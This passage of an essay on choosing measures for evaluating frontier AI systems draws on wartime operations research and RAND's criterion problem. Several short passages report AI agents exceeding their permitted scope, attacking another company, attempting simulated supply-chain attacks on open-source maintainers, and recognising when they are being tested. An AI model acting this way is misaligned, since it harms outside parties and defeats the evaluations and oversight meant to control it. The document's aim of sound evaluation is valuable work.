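# Choosing Measures for Evaluating Frontier AI Systems, and Why Single Measures Fail

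## Objectives, measures and criteria

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the tools and software it runs with. People test these systems to decide whether to release a model, what duties to place on its maker, or which model to buy, and to judge how fast the field is moving. Test scores alone rarely settle such questions, because one model seldom leads on everything that matters, so someone has to choose which scores count and how much. People can choose badly even when every test is accurate, a difficulty that economists at RAND, an American research institute, named the criterion problem.

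### Four terms

An objective is what the decision-maker ultimately wants. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) uses the example of a summer holiday, where a traveller may want to see a new part of the country, spend time outdoors and keep costs under control. A company that uses an AI system to handle customer refunds might want correct payments, a low bill and no customer's address sent to a stranger.

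A measure, or metric, is a rule that assigns a number to some aspect of a system or its results. The share of refunds paid correctly is a measure, and so is the cost of each request in dollars. When something has no natural unit, the evaluator has to build a scale. For example, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) grades how badly an AI agent has broken a rule by assigning the values 0.25, 0.5 and 1 to low, medium and high severity. The scale is usable, though no fact establishes that a medium violation is exactly half as bad as a severe one.

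Decision analysts call measures "attributes". *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* says a measure should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. AI evaluators often can't measure an objective directly. For example, nobody can observe before release how much harm a model will do in its first year of use, so evaluators count harmful errors on test tasks instead. That count is a proxy, which *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987) defines as an indirect measure of an ultimate objective. Evaluators also use proxies for convenience. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) warns that deciding to grade answers by machine pushes evaluators toward measuring whatever a machine can grade.

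A criterion is a rule for preferring one option to another, and it may use one measure or several. For example, "take the model with the highest accuracy" is a criterion that uses one measure, accuracy. Other writers use the word differently. Bond and colleagues note that what they call "objectives" are "criteria" to some writers. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to qualities of an answer, such as correctness or fluency. Whichever terms they use, evaluators who confuse a quality with the metric for it can no longer ask whether the metric is a good one, as Carro, Mester and colleagues warn. A buyer who treats a measure as a criterion makes a similar mistake.

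### Two models and one table

The following example is an invention, figures included. A company wants a model to process insurance claims and has tested two.

| Measure (invented figures) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (tasks completed correctly) | 90% | 84% |
| Cost per task | $0.30 | $0.20 |
| Harmful errors | 5 per 1,000 tasks | 1 per 1,000 tasks |
| Run-to-run variation (tasks on which repeated runs disagree) | 18% | 4% |

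Suppose the tests are exact and everyone accepts the figures. If the company's criterion is the highest accuracy, it buys A. If the criterion is the lowest cost per correctly completed task, it buys B, which costs about 24 cents per task compared with 33 cents for A. If the company wants the most accurate model that makes no more than two harmful errors per 1,000 tasks, it also buys B. Raising that limit to ten would change the choice to A.

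Converting everything to money still requires a judgment about how much a harmful error costs. Suppose a correctly processed claim is worth $5 and each harmful error costs the company H dollars. The value of a task is then $5 times the accuracy, minus the cost of the task, minus H times the rate of harmful errors. This is 4.20 − 0.005H for A and 4.00 − 0.001H for B, so A is worth more when H is below $50. From the same table, an office where a clerk catches most mistakes before any money leaves might put H at $20 and rightly buy A, while an office that pays out automatically might put it at $500 and rightly buy B.

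Run-to-run variation matters to a company that needs the same claim to go through every time. If each model is right half the time on the tasks where its runs disagree, A succeeds on every run for 81% of tasks and B for 82%, even though A's average accuracy is six points higher.

The right choice among these criteria depends on what the company wants and how it will use the model, so further testing of A and B would not settle it. Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, reached a similar conclusion using a simple mathematical model of software that directs intelligence analysts to useful information. They found that how well such software works depends on how it is used as well as on its own properties, and that metrics that do not match the user's priorities make it harder to pick the best system. They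 advise choosing the metrics before building the system.

A study by Rabanser and colleagues shows that accuracy and reliability can also diverge in models people use. They ran 15 models on two sets of tasks, one for general assistants and one for simulated customer service, and repeated every task five times. They measured consistency by computing (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaging over the tasks. A task that always succeeds scores 1, a task that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36. A task that always fails also scores 1, so consistency would make a poor criterion by itself. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Across 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially while overall reliability improved only a little. The study used only two sets of tasks, and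 the size of the gap could change with others.

### Benchmarks, scores and harnesses

Most published numbers about AI models come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models, and a score is the number that the rule yields for a particular model under particular conditions. Those conditions include the harness: the software around the model during the test, with its prompts, tools, memory and limits. (Some writers call this software a scaffold.)

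A model's score can depend on the harness more than readers of league tables would expect. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on two harnesses for Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026. On the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, its best score was 62.7%, at a cost of about $26,000. On the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, its best score was 99.9%, at a cost of about $19,000. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter, far above its best result on the Standard harness at any setting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3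 benchmark* (2026) describes how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also scored higher when its reasoning was retained and its conversations were condensed.

Astra's two scores measure different things, so neither is the true one. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. A customer who will run Astra with those features has good reason to look at the higher score, from the adapter, while anyone ranking companies against each other needs the lower one, from the Standard harness.

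### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A capability test measures what a system can do, while a propensity test measures what it tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in almost the same words. It also applies to the invented table, where accuracy depends mostly on capability, but harmful errors may come from lack of skill or from a tendency to continue when a careful worker would stop.

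In a capability test, the evaluator often tries to bring out the model's best performance by rewording prompts or allowing more reasoning, since a clumsy prompt reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. In a propensity test, the evaluator wants to see what the model would do if it weren't being tested. This is hard when the model can recognise a test, and OpenAI's system card for Astra, the safety document published with the model, lists such awareness as one of the limitations of its behavioural results.

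Propensity scores also behave differently from capability scores, because a propensity can be too strong or too weak. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best on average. A model that is too cautious takes the $10, and a reckless one goes for the $500. In their mathematics, more capability never lowers the chance of success, which is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve and σ an S-shaped function that climbs from 0 to 1. For a propensity they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), and scale the product so that its peak is 1. Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and success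 is likely only between the lower limit l and the upper limit u. When they pushed six families of language models toward one extreme or the other, capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did separately. "The higher the better" can therefore be the wrong criterion for a propensity, which may need a target range that changes with the task.

Propensity results depend heavily on the situations tested. After an incident in which its agents attacked another company, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in production, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. Yet *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, points to independent evaluations, described in OpenAI's system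 card, in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on the people who maintain widely shared software. Both results can be correct, because the zero rate covers only the situations in OpenAI's test. A buyer or regulator would want to know how closely those situations resemble the intended use. Capability tests sometimes yield evidence of propensity by accident. When UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reviewed 122 runs of its cyber testing, it found agents acting outside the permitted scope in 10 of them.

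### Three things called a single measure

People who object to judging AI by a single measure may mean one test score, one composite index, or one cutoff. These fail for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

A single test score leaves out relevant information about a model. Model A's score of 90% does not measure its harmful errors, and neither would a more precise estimate of that score. A high score also may not establish the ability that the test is named after. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove artificial general intelligence (AGI).

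A composite index, which combines several measures into one number, covers more than a single measure does, but its weights can decide the result. If consistency in the invented table is scored as 100% minus the variation, A gets 82 and B gets 96. Averaging consistency equally with accuracy puts B ahead by 90 to 86, but giving accuracy 80% of the weight puts A ahead by 88.4 to 86.4. The order flips when accuracy has 70% of the weight, and no measurement of either model can determine whether the weight should be above or below that. An average can also hide rare catastrophic failures. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still average well.

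A cutoff is a value of a measure at which a rule or duty takes effect. It reduces the measure to yes or no, so small measurement errors near the cutoff have large consequences. Suppose the insurance company tests each model on 1,000 tasks and rejects any that makes more than two harmful errors. If errors occur independently at the rates in the table, A will pass by luck about 12% of the time, and the company will reject B about 8% of the time. The result also omits how far a model was from the cutoff, as a model with two harmful errors passes just like a model with none.

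### Who needs a criterion

Developers need a criterion when they decide whether to release a model. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a high-level goal. Neither condition is a numerical threshold, and OpenAI assessed Astra with a mixture of automated benchmarks and expert judgement, so the criterion includes a decision about how much evidence of each kind is enough.

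Governments have to write the test for which models should carry legal duties before they have seen the models it will apply to. Carro and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act already builds benchmarks into several of its provisions. A poor criterion in a statute binds a whole industry and takes longer to fix than one in a company's internal policy.

The right measure for a buyer depends on how the system will be used. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the American standards agency NIST, lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports, and says that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective. The International Network's guide gives the example of software that screens job applicants. A firm worried about missing good people should favour recall, the share of strong candidates that the software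 finds. A firm short of interviewers may prefer precision, the share of the software's picks who are strong. The choice also depends on how closely staff will supervise the system. Rabanser and colleagues point out that staff may get good use from an agent that completes nine tasks in ten, even if they can't predict which ones it will get wrong, but that the same agent may be unacceptable working alone.

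To track how fast AI is improving, forecasters need a measure that means the same thing from one year to the next. After Astra's launch, many outlets compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The technology news site TNW, which had also run this comparison, explained in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness and the 99.9% from the adapter. When both models used the Standard harness, the gain was about 55 points, which is still very large, rather than the 92 points in the published comparison.

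## Measures of effectiveness in wartime operations research

The insurance company in the invented example had exact figures for both models and still had to decide which figures mattered. Analysts in the Second World War often faced the same choice with ships and aircraft. They called their work operations research. Philip Morse and George Kimball's *Methods of Operations Research* (1951) describes it as a scientific way of giving the people in charge a quantitative basis for their decisions. Both men had belonged to the US Navy's Operations Research Group, and they drew most of their examples from its work. In Britain, the physicist Patrick Blackett worked on the air war and then moved to the Admiralty, where he and his team studied the campaign against German submarines (Naval Gazing, *OR in the Atlantic*).

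The analysts used the term "measure of effectiveness" for a number that shows how well an operation is going. Morse and Kimball thought choosing this measure was often the most important decision in a study. In two of their cases, the analysts reversed their conclusion when they evaluated the same operation with a different measure.

### The convoy study

Merchant ships crossed the Atlantic in convoys, groups escorted by warships, and German submarines (U-boats) attacked them in packs. The Allies had to choose between many small convoys and fewer large ones. Large convoys were known to crowd the ports, and they were generally slower because ships lose speed when they hold formation.

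Morse and Kimball report an analysis of attacks on North Atlantic convoys in 1941 and 1942. Convoy sizes varied roughly threefold, but the average attack sank about the same number of ships at every size. The average numbers of escorts and U-boats were also similar across sizes, so differences in these numbers did not obscure an effect of size. Anyone who judged convoys by ships lost per attack would have concluded that size didn't matter, and might well have kept convoys small because large ones had drawbacks.

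But the Allies wanted ships to arrive, so they needed to know what share of the ships crossing the ocean the U-boats sank. Let p be the average number of attacks per convoy, k the number of ships sunk per attack and m the number of ships in a convoy. The share lost is then pk/m. If p and k stay the same, doubling the size of convoys halves the share lost.

As an invented example, suppose that 240 ships must cross, U-boats attack one convoy in four, and each attack sinks five ships. If the ships sail in eight convoys of 30, U-boats attack twice and sink ten ships, or 4.2%. If they sail in four convoys of 60, U-boats attack once and sink five ships, or 2.1%. Losses per attack are five ships in both cases.

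This arithmetic assumes that U-boats find a large convoy no more often than a small one. If doubling a convoy's size also doubled its chance of attack, there would be no gain. According to Naval Gazing, the analysts found that a large convoy was only very slightly easier to spot.

Larger convoys also made better use of escorts. In the same records, the number of ships lost per attack, k, was proportional to the number of U-boats in the pack, n, and roughly inversely proportional to the number of escorts, c, so k varied as n/c. U-boats sunk per attack varied as n × c. Dividing the second by the first gives the exchange rate, U-boats sunk per merchant ship sunk, which varied as c². With 32 escorts in the invented example, each small convoy gets four and each large one gets eight. Doubling the escorts halves the ships lost per attack to 2.5, lowers the share lost to about 1%, and quadruples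 the exchange rate. Morse and Kimball warn that these relations fail for very small and very large numbers of escorts, and their data on escorts were uneven. Watts (2017), in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, cites the historian Phillips O'Brien, who says that Blackett's group similarly found that losses depended on the ratio of escorts to attacking submarines, not the ratio of escorts to merchant ships.

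The constant number of ships lost per attack reflected German tactics as much as convoy size. U-boat commanders slipped into convoys individually and picked out targets. *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* (Lloyd, MacKay and Price, 2025) simulated an alternative that had worried Royal Navy analysts during the war, in which U-boats fire salvoes from a distance. Salvoes suited attacks on large, dense convoys, and they greatly increased the U-boats' success in the simulation. Had the Germans adopted them, k could have grown with m, and the case for large convoys would have been weaker. The share of ships lost would still have been the right measure, but analysts could no longer have predicted it from the old data.

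### Guns on merchant ships

Early in the war, enemy aircraft seriously damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. The British put antiaircraft guns on some of these ships, although other places also needed the guns. The crews had little training and shot down the attacking plane in only about 4% of attacks. For nearly a year, people argued over whether the guns were worth installing.

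The British had installed the guns to protect ships, which gunfire can do by spoiling a pilot's aim without hitting the plane. Counting only the aircraft shot down missed this benefit and made the guns look like a waste. The analysts therefore compared losses among ships that fired with losses among ships that had no gun or didn't use it. Naval Gazing reports that level bombers sank 25% of the ships that did not fire and 10% of those that did. Over 100 attacks, gunfire would save about 15 ships and bring down about four planes. The percentages are consistent with Morse and Kimball's statement that the guns cut the chance of sinking by more than half. Morse and Kimball found the same pattern for dive-bombing.

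The comparison is imperfect because nobody chose at random which ships would fire. A crew that did not fire may have been caught by surprise, and surprise would help the bomber whether or not the ship had a gun. The gap is wide enough that the guns probably saved some ships, though perhaps fewer than 15 in every 100 attacks.

Morse and Kimball say that this analysis settled the question. A reviewer from RAND disagreed in *The Analysts' Bookshelf* (1953), the book-review pages of an operations research journal, and asked how anyone could decide without knowing how often ships came under attack. The objection is sound. If a gun lowers the chance of sinking by 15 percentage points per attack, then for a ship attacked once every two years it prevents an expected loss of 0.075 ships per year, so it is worth buying if it costs less than 7.5% of the value of ship and cargo each year. For a ship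 attacked once in fifty years, the limit is 0.3%. The reviewer also asked what the guns could have achieved elsewhere and whether some other protection would have been better. The analysts had found a much better measure of what a gun did for a ship under attack, but deciding whether to buy guns also required knowing the attack rate and comparing the alternatives.

In another case the analysts did count the cost. Early in the Atlantic campaign the Allies fitted about 600 merchant ships with nets to catch torpedoes. The nets stopped about 85% of electric torpedoes, which made up 60% of the U-boats' supply, and 20% of the air-propelled type, which made up the rest. That comes to 59% of all torpedoes, but the nets covered only three-quarters of a ship, so they offered 44% protection. That figure made nets look like a good purchase, but U-boats torpedoed only 25 of the ships with nets, and only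 ten of those were known to have had their nets out. The analysts estimated that the nets had saved the equivalent of three to four ships and their cargoes, while fitting them had cost about twice what those ships and cargoes were worth. They recommended fitting no more ships with nets.

### Ships saved as a common unit

Thomas Edison, the inventor, advised the US Navy in the First World War and concluded that sinking submarines was only one way to save merchant ships, as the Naval Submarine League's *World War II Operations Research* notes. The number of submarines sunk is therefore an obvious but incomplete measure of a campaign against them. This mattered to British analysts in 1942 because the same aircraft could escort convoys, hunt U-boats in the Bay of Biscay or bomb the U-boats' bases, and the raids on the bases sank no submarines.

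Morse and Kimball converted each use of the aircraft into merchant ships saved per 100 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one plane). The raids took about 1,100 sorties and reduced the U-boats' time at sea by about 15 U-boat months. A U-boat on patrol sank about 0.8 ships a month, so the raids saved about 12 ships, or about one per 100 sorties. For the Bay patrols, they estimated half a U-boat sunk per 100 sorties, counted each sinking as six to eight ships saved, and added one ship for delaying other U-boats.

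| Use of aircraft, second half of 1942 | Ships saved per 100 sorties (Morse and Kimball) |
|---|---|
| Escorting only convoys under threat | about 30 |
| Patrolling the Bay of Biscay | 4 to 5 |
| Escorting all convoys all the time | about 3 |
| Bombing U-boat bases | about 1 |

These estimates are rough, and Morse and Kimball advise treating such options as equal unless they differ by a factor of about three. By that rule, the Bay patrols and constant escort count as equal, while protecting threatened convoys is clearly best. The estimates also omit practical limits. For example, commanders could borrow bombers from other missions to raid the bases, but could not use them to escort convoys.

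### The Battle of the Atlantic

Most accounts measure the whole campaign by two running totals, the tonnage of Allied shipping sunk and the number of U-boats lost. (A gross ton is a unit of volume, equal to 100 cubic feet of enclosed space in a ship.) In November 1942 U-boats sank nearly 730,000 gross tons, their highest monthly figure, and the Germans lost only 13 boats. Six months later Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, withdrew them from the North Atlantic.

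Watts argues that these totals don't show why the Allies won. He compares them to a football score, which shows who is ahead but not why. More detailed rates show how quickly the position changed in early 1943.

| North Atlantic, 1943 (Watts) | February | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of convoy ships sunk | 3.8% | 8.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Merchant ships sunk per U-boat lost | 1.43 | 5.27 | 1.33 | 0.54 |
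| U-boat patrols that sank nothing | 54% | 59% | 77% | 79% |

In March 1943 the Allies seemed to be losing badly, though even then most U-boat patrols sank nothing. By May the Germans were losing almost two U-boats for every ship they sank. Watts finds such rates, and how fast they change, more informative than totals, but he doesn't think they reveal the causes either. British codebreakers were reading German naval messages with some gaps, while the Germans read the Allied convoy cipher until June 1943. The Allies had new radar that U-boats could not detect, better equipment for locating radio transmissions, and long-range aircraft that covered waters aircraft had not reached before. The average convoy escort grew from 6.1 ships in 1942 to 8.3 in 1943.

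Historians weigh these causes differently. Ralph Bennett, who had worked on the decoded messages during the war, wrote that informed opinion favoured codebreaking as the decisive element. O'Brien gives it a subsidiary role. *Numbers are Essential*, a study of the convoy battles of that spring, credits reinforcements, including six new support groups and two more squadrons of very long-range aircraft. The causes also worked together, since knowing where a U-boat is helps little without ships or aircraft to send after it. Watts concludes that naming one decisive cause is a matter of judgement. Morse and Kimball's claim that larger convoys and escorts made the North Atlantic unprofitable for the Germans is also hard to test. It may well be partly true, but too much else changed in the same months to measure how much the larger convoys and escorts contributed.

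Historians also disagree about how near Britain came to being cut off. Many observers, during the war and later, thought it came close. Clay Blair, Andrew Roberts, O'Brien and Watts disagree. From January to April 1943 the Allies lost 264 ships totalling 1.5 million gross tons in all theatres, while American yards alone built 546 ships totalling 3.5 million. From January to May, 96% of merchant ships in North Atlantic convoys arrived. But at a 4% loss on every crossing, a ship would have about a one-in-three chance of sinking within ten crossings, so crews were in more danger than the arrival rate suggests.

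For 1942 the verdict changes with the losses one counts. Allied yards built about 7.1 million gross tons that year. U-boats sank 6.1 million, which leaves a gain of a million tons. Adding losses to other enemy action and to accidents brings the total to 8.3 million, and the gain becomes a shortfall of 1.2 million, before counting foreign ships that the Allies acquired. (The figures come from different compilations, so the differences are approximate.)

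The two sides are also partly answering different questions. In the passage Watts quotes, Blackett describes a fear of having too few ships to invade Europe in 1943 or even 1944. The Allies could have been short of ships for an invasion while Britain was still able to feed itself. Lloyd and colleagues take a position between the two sides. They think the U-boats had a chance of temporary victory in the winter of 1942–43, but they don't dispute that the Allies would have won in the end. The shipbuilding figures make a lasting blockade look unlikely but don't rule out a dangerous winter.

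### When a simple measure is enough

Morse and Kimball say that operations research succeeds first where operations are numerous, simple and alike, such as bombing raids on one type of target, and that large naval battles are too rare and too complicated for the same treatment. Repetition let wartime analysts use rates instead of counts. In one region, three-quarters of the flying was close to shore, and aircraft spotted more submarines there than farther out. But an hour of flying there was a tenth as productive as an hour in the outermost zone. The count alone might have persuaded planners to fly even more near the shore.

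The analysts also found out quickly whether they were right. When planners moved some flights offshore, the submarines there became more wary, and sightings per hour fell to about three times the inshore rate. The analysts could see how much of the improvement remained. In the Bay of Biscay they tracked a "sweep rate", CA/TN, where C is the number of sightings, A the area searched, T the hours flown and N the estimated number of U-boats present. In 1942 the rate fell to about a fifth of its earlier level after the Germans fitted receivers that detected British radar. It recovered in 1943 when the British changed to a shorter wavelength.

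Rough measures were good enough because the possible improvements were large. Morse and Kimball looked for gains of three times or more, which show up even when the data are accurate to only one significant figure. For example, a study of bombs dropped on submarines predicted that setting them to explode at 25 feet instead of 50 would at least triple the chance of success. Within a few months of the change, the effectiveness of attacks had more than doubled.

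Finally, people agreed on what they wanted. In the convoy study, they wanted more ships to arrive, so the analysts could show that one measure tracked this objective better than another. The insurance company is in a fairly similar position if it processes thousands of claims, hears about errors within weeks and knows what they cost. A government deciding whether a model could help cause a rare disaster has none of these advantages.

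Morse and Kimball admit that choosing a measure is sometimes hard even in peacetime. They ask whether the right measure of a traffic system is fewer accidents, more traffic or the ratio of the two. In an invented example, a city widens a road, and traffic rises from 10,000 to 20,000 cars a day while accidents rise from six to ten a year. The wider road is better by traffic and by accidents per car, but worse by total accidents. The city couldn't learn from more traffic data whether the extra journeys are worth four more accidents a year, and Morse and Kimball say the executive in charge must help decide.

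The problem was harder when they considered whether aircraft should bomb enemy cities or enemy ships. Measuring the damage in money could mislead, since a building's price may differ greatly from its worth to a country at war. They suggested counting the labour needed to replace what the bombs destroyed, and left out effects on morale because they couldn't express them in numbers. They thought such broad comparisons were usually futile unless the analyst worked at a high level of command. After the war, RAND's analysts attempted an even broader comparison, of bomber forces for a kind of nuclear war that nobody had fought.

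## The criterion problem at RAND

The US Army Air Forces set up Project RAND in December 1945 to advise them on weapons and methods for intercontinental air war. Some of its early supporters hoped to go much further than the wartime analysts had. Warren Weaver, who had run the government's Applied Mathematics Panel during the war, wanted a mathematical science of warfare built on a quantity he called military worth, the excess of an operation's return over its cost. RAND made its first large attempt at such a calculation, but the Air Force rejected the resulting recommendation. Over the following decade, RAND's economists tried to work out why analysts choose bad criteria.

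### A bomber for a single strike

Work on the Strategic Bombing Systems Analysis began in 1946. Edwin Paxson, who took charge in 1947, tried to put every part of an atomic attack on Soviet industry into equations. Watts describes how the job kept growing as the team found it would need well over a hundred equations to relate an aircraft's size, weight and engines to its performance. The team's model of duels between fighters and bombers gave the fighter a 60% chance of a kill from a position where wartime pilots had succeeded 2% of the time.

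In 1949 Frank Collbohm, who ran RAND, pressed the team for results, and Paxson narrowed the question. He assumed a fixed amount of fissile material for bombs and a fixed budget to buy and run a bomber force for four years, and asked which bombs and aircraft would do the most damage in a first strike. The study, report R-173 of March 1950, covered about 400,000 combinations of bomb and bomber.

The team judged the combinations by three ratios: damage for a fixed cost (ignoring losses), damage per pound of aircraft lost, and damage per aircrew lost. A turboprop, a propeller plane driven by a gas turbine, scored highest on the first two with a gross weight of about 107,000 pounds. A turboprop of about 170,000 pounds scored highest on the third. Measuring losses in aircrews instead of pounds of aircraft thus made the highest-scoring bomber more than 50% heavier. Both designs were cheap, had good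 range and needed no refuelling.

The Air Force was already committed to jets. It had ordered its first B-47s in 1948 and had settled with Boeing on an all-jet design for the larger B-52. General George Kenney of the Air University complained to the Air Force's chief of staff about the "budget" bombers, and his staff wrote a detailed critique. They argued that the turboprop's advantage depended on small budgets and that jets would be more efficient with larger ones. They also pointed out that R-173 ignored further strikes by surviving bombers, and that a study of several strikes would probably favour jets.

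Watts thinks the Air Force was right, partly because it still flies the B-52. That is weak evidence about the choice in 1950, since nobody built the turboprop fleet for comparison and the Air Force has modified the B-52 many times. But the B-52's long service shows how useful an aircraft can be for work that nobody planned, and a ratio based on one strike doesn't measure that.

### How two assumptions decided the result

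Kenney's staff mainly objected to the conditions under which Paxson's team had calculated the ratios. A simplified example with invented figures shows how much such conditions can matter. Suppose a country has 100 bombs. A turboprop costs $1 million and has a 50% chance of hitting its target and returning, while a jet costs $2 million and has an 80% chance. An aircraft that fails is lost along with its bomb.

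| Invented figures, 100 bombs | Targets hit by turboprops | Targets hit by jets |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million, one strike | 50 | 40 |
| $100 million, strikes until the bombs run out | 50 | 80 |
| $200 million, one strike | 50 | 80 |

With $100 million, the country can buy either 100 turboprops, which can carry all its bombs at once, or 50 jets, which can carry half. If the surviving jets can fly again, they deliver the rest. With $200 million, it can buy 100 jets and send every bomb on the first day, while extra turboprops would have nothing to carry. The turboprop is the better buy only if the budget is small and the war consists of one strike.

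Paxson's team fixed both conditions before comparing any aircraft, so the conditions acted as hidden criteria. The budget assumption soon proved wrong. President Truman had held defence spending to $14.3 billion for the fiscal year that began in July 1949. North Korea invaded the South three months after R-173 appeared, and the Defense Department's budget authority passed $47 billion the next fiscal year and $60 billion the year after. R-173 also assumed that the United States would still have no hydrogen bombs in 1960, but the country tested its first hydrogen device in 1952.

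Assuming a single strike also meant assuming a single purpose for the force. Watts notes that the United States might have wanted a limited strike to persuade Moscow to halt an invasion of Europe, or an attack on Soviet nuclear forces instead of cities. Damage to industry would have been a poor measure of the limited strike, because the aim was to leave the Soviets with a reason to stop.

RAND had taken a broader view in a 1948 study of American air defences, led by the engineer James Lipp. His group reasoned that even a defence that stopped 90% of atomic bombers would let enough through to cause catastrophic damage, and asked what part air defence should play in national policy. Watts considers the study's criteria much better than those of R-173. Lipp's group had an easier task in one respect, because it didn't recommend a particular defence system, so it didn't have to rank the alternatives.

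### The theory of 1951

In January 1951 Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics division, and five colleagues wrote "What Is the Best System?", the earliest statement of the criterion problem that Watts knows of. They argued that specialists and large computations could not identify the best system without a valid criterion, and that some criteria in use would pick out good systems only by accident.

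Their ideal criterion was a social utility function, a rule that assigns every outcome its full value to society. They said that nobody had such a function or knew how to derive one. They suggested approximating it by subtracting the value of the resources used from the value of the objectives achieved, such as Soviet targets destroyed. The best system is the one with the largest difference.

The subtraction is hard because targets and dollars have no common unit. In *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960), which Watts quotes, Hitch and McKean still saw no generally acceptable way to subtract dollars spent or aircraft lost from targets destroyed. Dollars are also an incomplete measure of cost because they leave out the lives lost in an operation and usually the value of the aircraft that survive it. According to the 1951 paper, a nation's political goals in war usually can't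 be put into numbers, so someone has to use judgement.

The economists were more definite about which measures to avoid. Engineers liked to maximize a physical output per unit of a physical input, such as damage per pound of aircraft lost. The 1951 paper argued that this normally leads to a wasteful choice, for two reasons. Returns diminish, so doubling one input while holding the others constant rarely keeps doubling the output. And a planner who economizes on one scarce input may waste others, for example by using more crews or fissile material than the saved aircraft are worth.

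### Why every optimization is incomplete

No analyst can compare everything, even with a good criterion. McKean (1953) gave three reasons for this in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, using the example of an industrial machinery firm that wants to find the best way to deliver parts to its customers.

First, analysts consider only some of the alternatives. The firm might compare railways with its own trucks and overlook air freight. A longer list wouldn't fully solve this, because shipping competes for money with everything else the firm could buy, including McKean's examples of bookkeepers and overhead cranes.

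Second, analysts can allow for only a few of the events outside their control. The firm's managers might move the plant, or sales might suddenly grow on the West Coast. Either event could reverse the ranking of trucks and railways.

Third, the criterion is always imperfect. The firm wants profits, but it can't reliably trace how each delivery method would affect sales, revenue and costs throughout the business, so it settles for a more manageable criterion, such as the lowest cost of delivering within 48 hours. McKean adds that "maximum profit" isn't a complete criterion either. One policy may bring more profit now and less later, and another may bring more on average with a greater risk of huge losses. The choice between them depends on how the managers feel about waiting and risk.

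McKean concludes that nobody can show that incomplete optimization generally leads toward what the decision-maker wants. Some partial analyses help, but others may do worse than a coin toss.

### Sub-optimization

Large organizations add a further difficulty because they divide up their decisions. Congress and the president allocate money among departments, which allocate it among programmes, and so on down to a supervisor who chooses between two machines. McKean uses the term sub-optimization for a choice from a narrow list of options at any level below the top. His lecture elaborated on *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, in which his colleague Hitch (1953) had warned that an analyst who calculates with the wrong criterion is answering the wrong question.

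A department can improve by its own criterion while making the whole organization worse off. McKean mentions a sales department that maximizes sales per dollar of selling expense. Suppose, with invented figures, that it can spend $1 million to sell $20 million of goods, or $3 million to sell $36 million. The department would choose the first plan, which brings in $20 per dollar spent rather than $12. But if the firm earns 25 cents on each dollar of sales before selling expenses, its profit is $4 million under the first plan and $6 million under the second.

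Private firms can at least check their departments against profits, but government offices usually can't and may adopt other criteria instead. McKean's examples are licences granted per dollar and letters written per typist. An office could raise its letters per typist by writing letters that nobody needed.

McKean thought prices inside an organization could sometimes help. The US Navy had begun to charge military units for clothing, printing and sea transport so that users would weigh the cost. He expected soldiers who bought clothes from an allowance to look after them, much as the Defense Department would want. But if they also had to buy rifles and hand grenades from that allowance, they might make choices that served the department badly.

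Neither man wanted analysts to give up small problems. Hitch held that analysts could reach useful conclusions about one part of an operation if they chose criteria consistent with the aims of the whole. To do this, they had to recognize the general features of the larger problem, but they didn't have to solve it. In *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, Hitch (1960) went further and argued that means and ends don't differ in kind. An aim at one level is a means to an aim at the level above, so an analyst may need to examine the higher aims before contributing anything useful at the lower level.

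### Common errors in choosing criteria

The sales department's mistake was to use a ratio that ignores scale. In a 1964 chapter that Watts quotes, McKean gave a military example of the same mistake. An old bombing system, already on hand, would destroy 10 targets for $1 billion, and a new one would destroy 200 for $50 billion. The old system destroys 10 targets per billion dollars and the new one only four, but a country that chose by this ratio might save money and lose the war.

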